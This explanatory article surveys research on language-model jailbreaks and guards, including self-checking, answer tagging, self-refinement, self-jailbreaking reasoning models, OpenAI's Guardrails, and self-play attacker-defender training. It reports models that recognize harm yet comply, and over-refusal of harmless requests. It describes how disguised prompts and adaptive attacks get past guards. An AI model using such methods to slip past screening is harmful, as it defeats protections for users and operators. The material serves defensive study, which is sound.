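# Can a language model guard against attacks it writes itself, and what do such guards cost users?

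## How one model can both write an attack and screen it

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which fragment comes next. A model trained only to continue text will continue harmful text as readily as any other, so developers train it further to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, but language models now write many of them. Developers also use language models to screen incoming prompts, so a single model can both write jailbreaks and screen for them. This appeals to developers because they already run the model and would rather not build a second one. However, a model that answers a disguised request may also let it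 through when screening.

### Why refusal can fail

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with help. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score for each answer adjusts the weights. This training gives the model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, not a list of forbidden topics to look up. Because the tendency is built from a finite number of wordings, the model may answer a harmful request worded in an unfamiliar way or refuse a harmless one that resembles an attack. For this reason, *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) included both harmful requests and harmless look-alikes in its 262,000 prompt-and-answer pairs for safety training, each in direct and reworded form.

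Part of the explanation is how models represent a request internally. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) of three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. At the last fragment of the user's request, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model wrongly answered still fell mostly in the harmful cluster. At the end of the formatting that closes the user's turn, the activations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

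To test whether the harmfulness and refusal signals were separate, the researchers added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and then artificially shifted the model's activations. Shifting them along the harmfulness direction made the model call a harmless request harmful, while shifting them along the refusal direction generally didn't change its answer. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high, and others sometimes push the harmfulness signal to the harmless side. A guard that uses the same model therefore still has a signal to detect when only refusal has failed, but may have none when both signals have failed.

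A model can recognize a harmful request and still answer it, even when nobody is attacking the model. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, after developers had trained them on ordinary mathematics or code. On 313 plainly harmful prompts, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time and the reasoning versions 60 to 95% of the time, though a score of only 2 on a five-point scale was enough to count as harmful. Yet when asked to label the same prompts safe or unsafe, the reasoning models chose "unsafe" with 95 to 99% accuracy. This is encouraging for using a model to screen its own inputs, but these prompts were not disguised.

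### Three roles and four ways to share them

The attacker writes the attack prompt, and the target is the model that the prompt is meant to make misbehave. The guard decides whether a prompt or an answer goes through. It can be another model, a simpler classifier or a check inside the target. Experiments also need a judge, a model or person that decides afterwards whether an answer was harmful or a refusal but doesn't block anything. An attack is self-generated if the target wrote the prompt and cross-model if another model did.

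"The same model" can fill more than one of these roles in four ways, and the differences between them are large.

1. The same weights run in two separate sessions. One conversation produces a disguised request, and somebody pastes it into a new conversation that has no record of the old one. Kim, Park and Choi (2025), in *Self-HarmLLM*, tested this set-up.
2. The same weights receive a screening instruction. The developer asks the target's own weights to classify a prompt or an answer, which makes a self-guard. *SelfGrader* (2026) allows for this wherever the defender can run the target directly, and otherwise uses a separate model.
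3. The guard comes from the target's model family. Llama Guard, for instance, is a Llama model that its developer, Meta, fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to label text as safe or unsafe. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, placed a version of it before a Llama target. The weights differ but have a common ancestry.
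4. One set of weights learns both roles. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had a single model write attacks and answer them, and trained it on the results of both, a method known as self-play.

Evidence about one arrangement does not necessarily apply to another. Two sessions of the same model have all the same learned weaknesses but do not share context. A fine-tuned guard has been trained to classify in a way the target has not, and self-play changes the weights of the attacker and defender together.

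The case seems most paradoxical when a model writes the attack in one session and receives it in another. To disguise a harmful request without losing its point, the model must keep track of that point and have some sense of which wordings lead to refusal. Kim and colleagues take it as a starting assumption, not a finding, that a model best understands its own response boundaries. If so, it seems strange that the same model would answer the disguised request in the next session, since a model that can hide the harm ought to be able to find it.

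A model may miss an attack it wrote itself because the writing and screening sessions receive different information. The writing session receives the original request, with its intent stated openly, and can produce any one of many texts that suit that purpose. The screening session receives only the disguised text and has to infer the purpose from it, even though someone with an innocent reason might have written the same text. Similarly, a crossword setter can be baffled by her own clue a year later without having lost any skill. This argument doesn't show that a model does worse on its own disguises than on another model's, which would take an experiment comparing the two.

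### Where a guard can sit

A guard on the prompt runs before the target model. It works even when the target's internals are hidden, and it saves the target from generating an answer that nobody will receive. However, *HE-Guardrail* (2026) points out that such a guard can use only the information in the input. This limit showed in tests by Cai and colleagues, where Llama Guard 2, given only the prompt, caught 71.6% of the prompts that one automated attack method had produced against a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

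A guard that checks the answer has an easier task than one that checks the prompt, because an answer is often plainly harmful when the prompt was not. But it adds delay and computation, since the target must first generate text that the guard may discard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that uses both guards. One classifier filters the answer while the target is still producing it, and another screens the prompt and also blocks attempts to get around the answer classifier. The system is meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single attack strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain.

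As a compromise between the two positions, Cai and colleagues had small, cheap models draft answers to each prompt, then gave the guard both the prompt and the drafts before the target ran. This reduced the share of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with the prompt-only guard. The standard deviation was about as large as the average, so the benefit varied widely.

A guard can also cover the whole exchange by reading the prompt and the answer together. It can go further and read the entire conversation, which matters when harm builds up over several messages. *SoK*, a survey of guards (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), separates how much text a guard assesses (single words, whole prompts and answers, or complete sessions) from when it does so. Developers combine these options, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor to the system with two classifiers, which includes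 exchange classifiers, two-stage classifiers and probes.

The last place for a guard is inside the model, where a linear probe, a small classifier, uses the target's activations instead of its text. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard is similar. It compares the activations at the end of a request with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and blocks the request if they are nearer to the harmful average. This doesn't require running a second model, but the operator needs access to the target's internals. On prompts that had already jailbroken one of the three targets, Latent Guard flagged 75.0% of one type of attack, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, but only 53.5% of another type, compared with 91.4% for Llama Guard 3. A target's activations can evidently contain a usable warning signal about a request that the target goes on to answer, but they don't always.

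### What the measures count

Wang and colleagues count an attack on a guarded system as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the judge finds the answer harmful. The model and the guard must therefore both fail on the same prompt. The following example uses invented counts to show how this definition affects the usual measures.

| Outcome | 200 attack attempts | 1,000 harmless requests |
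|---|---:|---:|
| Guard blocks | 150 | 30 |
| Guard allows, target refuses | 30 | 20 |
| Guard allows, target answers | 20 (all harmful) | 950 |

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful answer, which here is 20 of 200, or 10%. The guard on its own let through 50 of 200, or 25%, which Wang and colleagues call the pass guardrail rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the guard flags as harmful, here 30 of 1,000, or 3%. Over-refusal counts every harmless request that is refused or blocked, whichever layer is responsible, and here it affects 50 people in 1,000, or 5%. A paper that reports only the guard's false positives can therefore leave out harmless requests that other layers refuse.

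The same counts can also reveal shared blind spots. Suppose that the 200 attacks would draw 40 harmful answers from the target with no guard. The guard misses a quarter of all attacks, so if its misses were unrelated to the target's weaknesses, about 10 of those 40 answers would still get out. The table has 20. The extra 10 come from prompts that both get past the guard and draw harmful answers from the target. A guard with a respectable detection rate may add little protection if its misses are concentrated among such prompts.

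Most guards produce a score and block whatever exceeds a threshold, so the operator can trade one error for the other. *SelfGrader* writes the aim as minimising a sum:

P(attack succeeds) + P(guard flags a harmless request)

In the example, the guard scores 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13, compared with 0.20 for no guard. Blocking everything scores 0 + 1 = 1, which is never better than having no guard. The sum gives equal weight to a percentage point of either error, but an operator with few attackers and millions of ordinary users might well choose different weights.

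Published attack success rates are hard to compare because researchers count tries and judge success differently. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports that attacks on a 2023 version of GPT-4 succeeded for 79.9% of 159 harmful requests, but successful attacks took 8.61 tries on average. Allowing only one try per request will produce a lower rate for the same model. To judge success, Zhao and colleagues searched answers for stock refusal phrases, while Yong and Bach had a language model grade the harm.

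### How models came to test models

Developers once relied mainly on people to find such failures, but people are expensive and miss some of them. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of release, after users provoked it into sending racist messages. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a model to search for failures instead. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults.) Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, wrote half a million opening questions, and a chatbot running on Gopher answered them. A classifier fine-tuned from a much smaller version of Gopher then classified the replies as offensive or not. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of the questions (3.7%). Training the attacking model with reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained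 the same word, because it was repeatedly exploiting one weakness. In DeepMind's summary of the work, Perez and colleagues present the method as one tool among many.

In this early experiment, the attacker, target and judge all came from a single model family. Perez and colleagues warned that biases learned from training data would limit both the attacker and the classifier. They also expected a large overlap between the problems a model has and the problems it can find as an attacker, though they did not measure it. They saw this overlap as an advantage for developers, because outsiders could not easily use the target against itself. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, assume that any user can copy a model's output from one session into another.

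Human testing continued alongside automated testing. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's tests. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, but the other types showed no such trend. Two years later, the WildTeaming project collected tactics from real users' chat logs and had language models combine them into new attacks.

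Perez and colleagues had already proposed training attacker and target together, so that each failure would lead to a repair. This is now one of four views on how to guard a model, and its supporters expect the defence to improve as the attack does. A second group would have the finished model check its own inputs and answers, which requires no new training. A third puts a separately trained guard in front of the model. The fourth group, the sceptics, trusts no guard until adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust the attack to it, have tried hard and failed. The groups disagree about whether a guard that shares the target's weights or ancestry also shares its blind spots, and about how many harmless requests a developer should turn away to prevent one harmful answer.

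## Asking a model to check its own inputs and answers

The easiest guard to set up is the model that an operator already runs. The operator sends the incoming prompt or the finished answer to the same model and asks whether the text is harmful. This takes no new training data, and the guard improves whenever the model does. The guard can also process anything the model can write, including text in Welsh or a programming language, which a small classifier trained on English conversation may be unable to process.

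It may also be easier for a model to judge an answer than to avoid producing it. A model usually has to refuse in its first few words, and once it has begun to comply it tends to carry on, because its training favours coherent text. A judge reads the finished text in a new session, so it has no earlier words of its own to stay consistent with. As *Self-Guard* (2023) points out, a judge also has more information, because it sees the answer as well as the question. There is no obvious reason why a prompt designed to make a model answer would also make it misjudge that answer, particularly if the judge never sees the prompt.

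### A second call to the same model

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested the simplest version of this check. The target model answers the user's prompt as usual. A program then puts the answer, without the prompt, into a fixed question asking whether the text is harmful, and sends the question to a fresh session. If the model replies that the text is harmful, the program withholds the answer.

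The researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Each model then judged both sets. The catch rates below are for the better arrangement, in which the judge read the answer before the question.

| Judge | Author of the answers | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged, question last | Harmless answers flagged, question first |
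|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 98% | 9% | 42% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 38% | 80% |

Putting the question before or after the answer made little difference to how much harm the judges caught, but it greatly changed how often Llama 2 raised false alarms, so comparing catch rates alone would miss this difference. With the question first, Llama 2 flagged even an answer about opening a spreadsheet.

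Phute and colleagues concluded that the check cut attack success to "virtually 0", but their experiment can't support a claim that strong. Most importantly, nobody tried to mislead the judge. One miss in 50 is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. The researchers hand-picked Llama 2's harmful answers for being explicit, which made them easier to recognize, and they could not get one well-known automated attack to work.

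*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) similarly criticised the earlier work for not testing attacked inputs thoroughly on enough models. In its own tests, general-purpose models judged attacked prompts and answers with high accuracy, even when an automated attack had altered the prompts to defeat Llama Guard and commercial moderation services. The researchers also found attacks that worked on the self-check, but they still considered it the strongest defence then available. They accepted that stronger attacks might follow, a concern sceptics have about every guard.

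### A model that tags its own answers

A second call adds time and computation to every request. *Self-Guard* avoids the second call by training the target model to end each answer with a tag, either "harmful" or "harmless". A filter of fewer than ten lines of code then removes the tag from answers marked "harmless" and passes them on, and replaces answers marked "harmful" with a stock message.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns what the tags mean from 3,500 toxic and 3,500 non-toxic comments, each with an explanation of why it is harmful or harmless. In the second, it learns to add tags from 447 harmful and 447 harmless questions, each with an answer and the correct tag. Models trained only in the first stage never added a tag, and those trained only in the second usually let more attacks through than models trained in both.

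The researchers applied this to two versions of Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion weights and little safety training. They asked each version 200 harmful questions, plainly and inside nine known jailbreaks. The average attack success rate fell from 61.1% to 5.2% for the older Vicuna and from 57.8% to 7.15% for the newer one. Instructing the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, with no extra training, lowered the rates only to 44.0% and 41.9%. Many of the remaining failures were not dangerous, because the model had given a harmless answer to a harmful question and tagged it correctly.

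Self-Guard did much worse in a broader test, which combined 666 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online with 390 questions on 13 subjects forbidden by OpenAI's usage policies at the time. It lowered the average attack success rate only from 56.1% to 38.2% for the older Vicuna, and from 44.7% to 28.9% for the newer. Results varied sharply by subject. With the older Vicuna, fewer than 9% of attempts succeeded on malware, fraud or hate speech, but 87% succeeded on financial advice, up from 52% without the tags. The rise probably comes from the design, which encourages the model to answer everything and relies on the tag to block harmful answers. Financial advice is not harmful in the ordinary sense, so the model tagged it "harmless" and the filter let it through. When the researchers added training examples for six of the neglected subjects, the averages fell below 10%. A self-guard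 may therefore pass a text that the model has interpreted correctly, if the developer's rules differ from what the model has learned to label harmful.

It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the model checking itself. The researchers could not retrain GPT-3.5, so they used the tagging version of Vicuna as an outside guard for it. On the plainly harmful subjects, this cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-3.5 by 42.9 percentage points, compared with 47.2 points when the same Vicuna tagged its own answers. The starting rates may have differed, but the training in tagging seems to have mattered more than any advantage a model has in checking its own text.

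*Self-Guard* handles harmless requests better than ordinary safety training does. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, would not explain how to open a bottle of beer. When the researchers told it to be harmless, it also rejected 41% of 200 harmless questions placed inside a well-known jailbreak prompt. Self-Guard training made the model less prone to both errors. Vicuna, given the same training, scored within 1% of its original results on four general tests. The drop in refusals fits the argument for judging answers, because an alarming word in a question matters less when the model can also read the harmless answer.

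If an attacker can get the model to write "harmless" after a harmful answer, no other check remains. The researchers tried replacing the two tags with secret code words, so that an attacker would not know which word to aim for, and success rates stayed between 4.7% and 5.75%. This shows that the model can learn other tags, but the researchers did not test whether an attacker could still force the wrong one. They accept that there will always be some prompt that produces harmful text with a harmless tag. Because the tag comes last, the operator must also hold back the answer until the model has finished it, whereas chatbots usually display text as they write.

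### Criticism and rewriting

Blocking an answer leaves the user with nothing. In self-refinement, the model instead criticizes its answer and writes a better one. Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024) tested this on 619 jailbreak prompts in *Break the Breakout*. The target model first answers with no defence, and a separate scoring model rates how harmful the answer is. If the score is too high, the target model explains what is wrong with its answer and rewrites it using that criticism. The cycle repeats until the score is low enough or it reaches a limit on rounds.

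A single round cut the attack success rate from 74.1% to 2.0% for Starling and from 79.7% to 5.3% for Zephyr, two 7-billion-parameter models with little safety training. Three other defences that required no training left the rate between 48% and 64%.

However, this is only partly a self-check, because the scoring model, rather than the target, decides whether an answer is harmful. The target is then told that there is a problem. Kim, Yuk and Cho wrote the instruction this way because models without safety training might otherwise approve a harmful answer for doing what the user asked. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can repair an answer once it is told that the answer is bad, but not that it can detect a bad answer itself. The same scoring model also produced the final success rates, so any harmful answer that it wrongly passed would have skipped the rewriting and then counted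 as safe. It classified about 95.6% of answers correctly on the benchmark its makers used, so a measured attack success rate of 2% is smaller than its error rate.

Most of the failures occurred in the rewriting, not the criticism. Typically, the target correctly described what was wrong with its answer, then wrote another harmful one because the original jailbreak was still in its context and it kept following those instructions. When the researchers marked the earlier exchange as material to work on rather than instructions to follow, one round brought the rates down to 0.5% for Starling and 1.8% for Zephyr. Up to ten rounds brought both to 0.2% or less, but each round required two more pieces of writing.

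The study reports no over-refusal rate because it measured helpfulness only on safe answers to jailbreak prompts. After one round, the average helpfulness score was slightly lower for Starling (4.18 instead of 4.47) and higher for Zephyr (5.44 instead of 5.01), but the two averages cover different sets of answers. In principle, rewriting should inconvenience users less than blocking, because they still receive an answer when a harmless one is wrongly flagged.

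### Recognizing harm and helping anyway

A model can recognize harm and still take part in it, contrary to a stronger claim sometimes made for self-checking. The rewriting failures are evidence of this, as are the reasoning models that labelled harmful requests correctly but answered most of them. Yong and Bach use the term self-jailbreaking for the reasoning by which a model persuades itself to answer, without any jailbreak from the user. Typically the model notes that the request is harmful, then assumes an innocent purpose that the user never mentioned.

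The researchers found this in models from several families, with between 0.6 and 32 billion weights. Self-jailbreaking accounted for roughly 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In more than 85% of the cases, the model had correctly written earlier in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. GPT-5 identified the cases, with 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall on 250 examples that the researchers labelled by hand.

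Nothing in the training material taught the models to do this. One of them, s1.1, had learned to reason from only 1,000 science problems and puzzles. The researchers searched these for the phrases s1.1 most often used to excuse harmful requests and found none. They argue that training on reasoning makes a model more willing to comply in general, and that its own arguments then lower its internal estimate of harm. To test this, they measured s1.1's activations before and after 102 self-jailbreaking sentences. On average, the signal for compliance rose by 3.1 and the signal for harmfulness fell by 2.9. Both signals barely changed when they had the model write a sentence without an excuse at the same point instead. Artificially raising the harmfulness signal after a self-jailbreaking sentence made the model refuse more often.

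A self-guard that uses a second call may work, because the model then gets the direct question that these models still answered correctly. A check inside the answering session looks more vulnerable, because the model may have reasoned itself out of its first impression before it gives a verdict. A separate judge that reads the target's reasoning could be swayed too, since the excuses that s1.1 wrote also worked on safety-trained models from another family. *Self-Guard* predates these reasoning models, so it is unknown whether a tag at the end of a long chain of reasoning would be reliable.

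Yong and Bach retrained s1.1 from its starting point with only 50 extra examples of careful reasoning about safety. The attack success rate on plainly harmful requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and the model did as well as before on mathematics and science. For a Llama model, the rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. About 37% of the safe answers from the retrained s1.1 still contained self-jailbreaking passages, but the model was less compliant and refused despite them.

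The repair was weaker against jailbreaks. Three known attacks succeeded against the retrained s1.1 between 14.3% and 16.8% of the time, and a large collection of varied jailbreaks succeeded 19.7% of the time, down from 90.7%. Adding more of the same examples did not help much. Jailbreaks from that collection succeeded 21.4% of the time against a Llama model trained with all 1,000 examples and 24.6% of the time against one trained with 50. The researchers conclude that safety training needs examples of attacks as well as plain harmful requests. Mathematics and science scores do not measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless users.

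### OpenAI's Guardrails

Self-checking has since moved from experiments into products. In October 2025 OpenAI released Guardrails, a toolkit for developers who build on its models. According to Malwarebytes' *Researchers break OpenAI guardrails* (2025), it came out in the same month as AgentKit, OpenAI's tool for building agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). OpenAI's overview explains that developers replace the usual software for calling its models with a version that runs their chosen checks on every call, before, alongside or after the target's work.

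Several of these checks use a language model as the judge, including two that look for attacks. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes one that reads an agent's planned actions and their results and checks whether they serve what the user wanted. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes the other, in which a model looks for jailbreaks in up to the last ten turns of the conversation and returns a verdict with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. OpenAI suggests a threshold of 0.7, and advises raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 if too many harmless prompts set off the alarm and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. The jailbreak check looks for manipulation, not harmful content, so a separate moderation check has to catch undisguised dangerous requests.

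The developer chooses which model acts as the judge. The example settings use GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model. If the application also runs on GPT-4.1 mini, the model is guarding itself in the strict sense. More often, the application's model and the judge will presumably be related models.

OpenAI tested four judges on 4,000 conversations, half of them jailbreak attempts. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless conversations, GPT-4.1 caught all the attacks, GPT-5 caught 99.7%, and GPT-4.1 mini, the default, caught none. The likely reason is that GPT-4.1 mini gives its highest confidence score to more than 1% of harmless conversations, so any threshold strict enough to let those conversations through also lets every attack through. Calculating from the other figures in OpenAI's table shows that it catches at least 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of about 3%. The larger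 judges were slower, with a median check time of 3.0 seconds for GPT-4.1 and 7.4 seconds for GPT-5, compared with 1.5 seconds for GPT-4.1 mini.

The near-perfect scores may also overstate how well a judge would work in practice. OpenAI had GPT-4.1 write the harmless conversations by expanding single prompts into longer dialogues, while most of the attacks came from a collection made with GPT-4o. A judge might partly be telling the two sources apart by style, which would not help it with real users. The attacks also weren't designed to get past this particular guard.

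HiddenLayer's *Same Model Different Hat*, published within days of the release, objects that when the same type of model both responds and judges, the two could be misled together. HiddenLayer is a security firm that sells a competing product, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though the objection could still be right. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly, and its undated documentation for the jailbreak check still describes a language model as the judge and does not mention the problem. A single successful attack shows that the two models can fail together, but not how often they do.

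OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* suggests another limit of asking a general-purpose model to judge. It compares two of OpenAI's open models with versions fine-tuned by the company to classify text according to a written policy. On an internal test that required applying several policies at once, the larger general model was right 32.5% of the time and its fine-tuned version 46.3%, still less than half. The two have the same ancestry and size, so the general model evidently had more ability to judge than it showed when simply asked.

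## Training one model to attack and defend at once

A self-check doesn't change the model's weights, so a disguised request that gets past it today will probably get past it tomorrow. In self-play, training adjusts the weights after each successful attack to make the same attack less likely to work again. If a model can disguise harmful requests that it then fails to recognize, the most direct remedy is to train it to recognize them.

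Liu and colleagues call their version Self-RedTeam and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They object that attackers and developers take turns in ordinary safety training. Attackers look for faults in a finished model, developers retrain it on those faults, and the attackers start again, so each side adapts to an opponent that has since changed. Self-RedTeam updates both sides at every training step.

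### One round of the game

Each round starts from a seed prompt, a request that states its purpose openly. Liu and colleagues took 26,000 seeds from WildJailbreak, the WildTeaming project's dataset. Half are harmful, and the other half are harmless but similar in form. For example, one harmful seed asks for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart asks for one that reads public government files.

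Half of each group goes straight to the defender. The other half goes first to the attacker, which is the same model under different instructions. The attacker has to turn a harmful seed into a less recognizably harmful prompt with the same purpose, and a harmless seed into a prompt that looks suspicious but is still harmless. The model then switches to the defender role and answers the new prompt.

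In both roles, the model writes out its reasoning before its attack or response. The opposing role never sees this reasoning, and the judge doesn't score it. The defender therefore sees the attack without the plan behind it, like a screening session that receives a disguised request.

The judge is a separate model, WildGuard, with 7 billion weights. It labels whether the attacker's prompt is harmful, whether the defender's answer is harmful, and whether that answer is a refusal. These labels determine a score for each role, and reinforcement learning uses both scores to adjust the weights that the attacker and defender share. Since the two roles pull those weights in opposite directions, the researchers rescale each role's scores against that role's average. They found this step critical for a single model to learn both roles.

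### Why the attacker gains from a needless refusal

If the only aim were to avoid harmful answers, the defender would soon learn to refuse everything. The main score therefore has two parts. In the harm part, the defender gains h points for a harmless answer and loses h for a harmful one. The refusal part depends on the prompt as well:

- +f if the prompt is harmful and the defender refuses, or if the prompt is harmless and the defender answers
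- −f if the prompt is harmful and the defender doesn't refuse, or if the prompt is harmless and the defender refuses

The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, so the game is zero-sum. The table below sets both h and f to 1 for illustration.

| Prompt | Defender's response | Harm part | Refusal part | Defender's score | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | Helps | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
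| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmful | Gives harmless help | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With the harmless seed about reading public files, the attacker loses 2 points if the defender helps despite the suspicious wording, and nothing if the wording makes the defender refuse. Training therefore pushes the attacker to search for harmless prompts that the defender refuses, and each one it finds trains the defender to answer that kind of prompt. With the harmful seed about deleting files, the attacker loses 2 points if the defender refuses and gains 2 if the defender writes the program.

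The attacker could cheat by turning a harmless seed into a harmful request. To discourage this, training gives it a further reward when the judge's label for the new prompt matches the seed's, and a penalty when it doesn't. Both roles also gain points for following the required format and lose points for breaking it.

The last row shows that a defender that answers a harmful request with safe, useful information scores no better than one that refuses a harmless request. The reward therefore has the drawback of favouring flat refusal over tactful redirection.

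### What the equilibrium theorem proves

Liu and colleagues justify the design with a theorem about a simplified game. Let x be the attacker's prompt, y the defender's answer and r(x, y) a score between −1 and 1. The attacker A tries to make the average score as low as possible, and the defender D tries to make it as high as possible:

min over A, max over D, of E[r(x, y)]

An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe one scores 0 or more. A bare refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. According to the theorem, the defender then gives a safe answer to every possible prompt.

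To prove this, suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible score. At equilibrium the attacker can't do better by switching strategies, so its existing strategy must already hold the defender to −1. But the defender could score 0 against any attacker by refusing everything. It would gain by switching, so a pair in which the defender scores below 0 can't be an equilibrium.

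However, the theorem does not show that training reaches the equilibrium it describes, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their trained models still give some harmful answers, so according to the theorem they have not reached it. The proof also assumes that one player can change strategy while the other's stays fixed, but an update to shared weights can change both.

"Safe" in the theorem means only that the reward model scores the answer 0 or higher. If the reward model scores some kind of harmful answer as safe, an equilibrium defender may keep giving it.

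The theorem also allows for a useless defender that refuses every prompt. Such a defender never scores below 0, so it satisfies the theorem's conclusion. It can even be part of an equilibrium, if the attacker sends only prompts to which no answer scores better than a refusal. In practice, the supply of harmless seeds and the refusal reward work against this outcome. Liu and colleagues therefore restate the theorem for a restricted game, in which the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts and the defender must not refuse them. They claim only that training approximates this game if the penalties for breaking these rules are large enough, because training can't enforce the rules exactly.

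### How much safer the models became

Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Llama and Qwen families, and the table gives percentages for two of them. The HarmBench attacks are cross-model attacks because their makers prepared them against 22 other models. XSTest is a set of harmless questions with alarming wording. AlpacaEval measures how often a grader prefers the model's answers over GPT-4o's on ordinary requests.

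| Test | Qwen2.5-14B before | After | Llama 3.1 8B before | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 74.2 | 37.2 | 67.5 | 21.4 |
| Jailbreaks from the DAN collection that succeed | 21.7 | 10.6 | 54.0 | 23.9 |
| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 13.1 | 6.4 | 25.9 | 14.4 |
| Harmless prompts styled as attacks, answered | 99.2 | 96.9 | 98.4 | 93.6 |
| XSTest questions answered | 95.6 | 96.3 | 92.4 | 94.9 |
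| AlpacaEval win rate | 36.9 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 21.4 |

The training cut attack success by about half or more in each case, and the models still answered nearly as many harmless requests. Still, more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the trained Qwen model. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 95%" matches Llama's results on plain harmful requests, where the failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, but such requests are a poor main test of resistance to jailbreaks.

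Attackers that respond to the target are a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its prompt after seeing each answer, succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 21.8% of the time before training and 10.8% after. In X-Teaming, GPT-4o plans an attack over several messages and another model carries it out. X-Teaming's success rate fell only from 76% to 66%. This test used only 50 harmful goals, so the drop was from 38 successes to 33, which could be due to chance.

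The drop was similarly small for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model (88% to 80%) but larger for the 3-billion-weight one (88% to 62%). Each training round consists of one prompt and one answer, so the models were never trained against an attack spread over several messages.

The figures above come from combining self-play with other training data. Self-play alone made Qwen2.5-14B safer, with WildJailbreak attacks succeeding 27.2% of the time, but its AlpacaEval win rate dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed in 30,000 examples of the starting model's own answers to ordinary and harmless prompts. This restored the quality of its conversation but lost some of the safety gain. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 78.9% before and after.

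### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

Training a defender on fixed prompts is simpler than self-play, so self-play is worth using only if the attacker's improvement makes the defender better. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods, mixing the same ordinary examples into both. WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 50.5% of the time after defender-only training and 37.2% after self-play. The defender-only model answered slightly more of the harmless prompts styled as attacks (98.8%, compared with 96.9% for self-play).

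On other tests the advantage was smaller or absent. Jailbreaks from the DAN collection succeeded about equally often against the two 14-billion-weight models (10.4% and 10.6%), and the HarmBench results were also nearly equal for the two versions of the 7-billion-weight Qwen (15.9% and 16.1%). The clearest gains were on WildJailbreak, the dataset that supplied the seeds. The seeds were all plain requests, so the defender-only models may have seen no disguised attacks in training. If so, part of the gain could come from practice on any disguised attacks rather than from an attacker that adapts.

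Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, separated the two explanations more clearly. Their system, AdvGame, trains an attacker and a defender with separate weights. In one version the attacker kept learning to win, and in another it was fixed after learning only to write in the right format. Against a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time before training, 16.6% after training with the fixed attacker and 8.5% after training with the learning one. On HarmBench the two versions were almost level, at 5.1% and 4.7%. A learning attacker helps, but most of the benefit comes from training against a fixed one that writes disguised prompts.

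Training the defender as well also improves the attacker, by making its attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks, much as Perez and colleagues' attacker had kept using one word. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%. Repeating a tactic that works is less useful there because the defender soon learns to resist it.

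### Hidden reasoning and over-refusal

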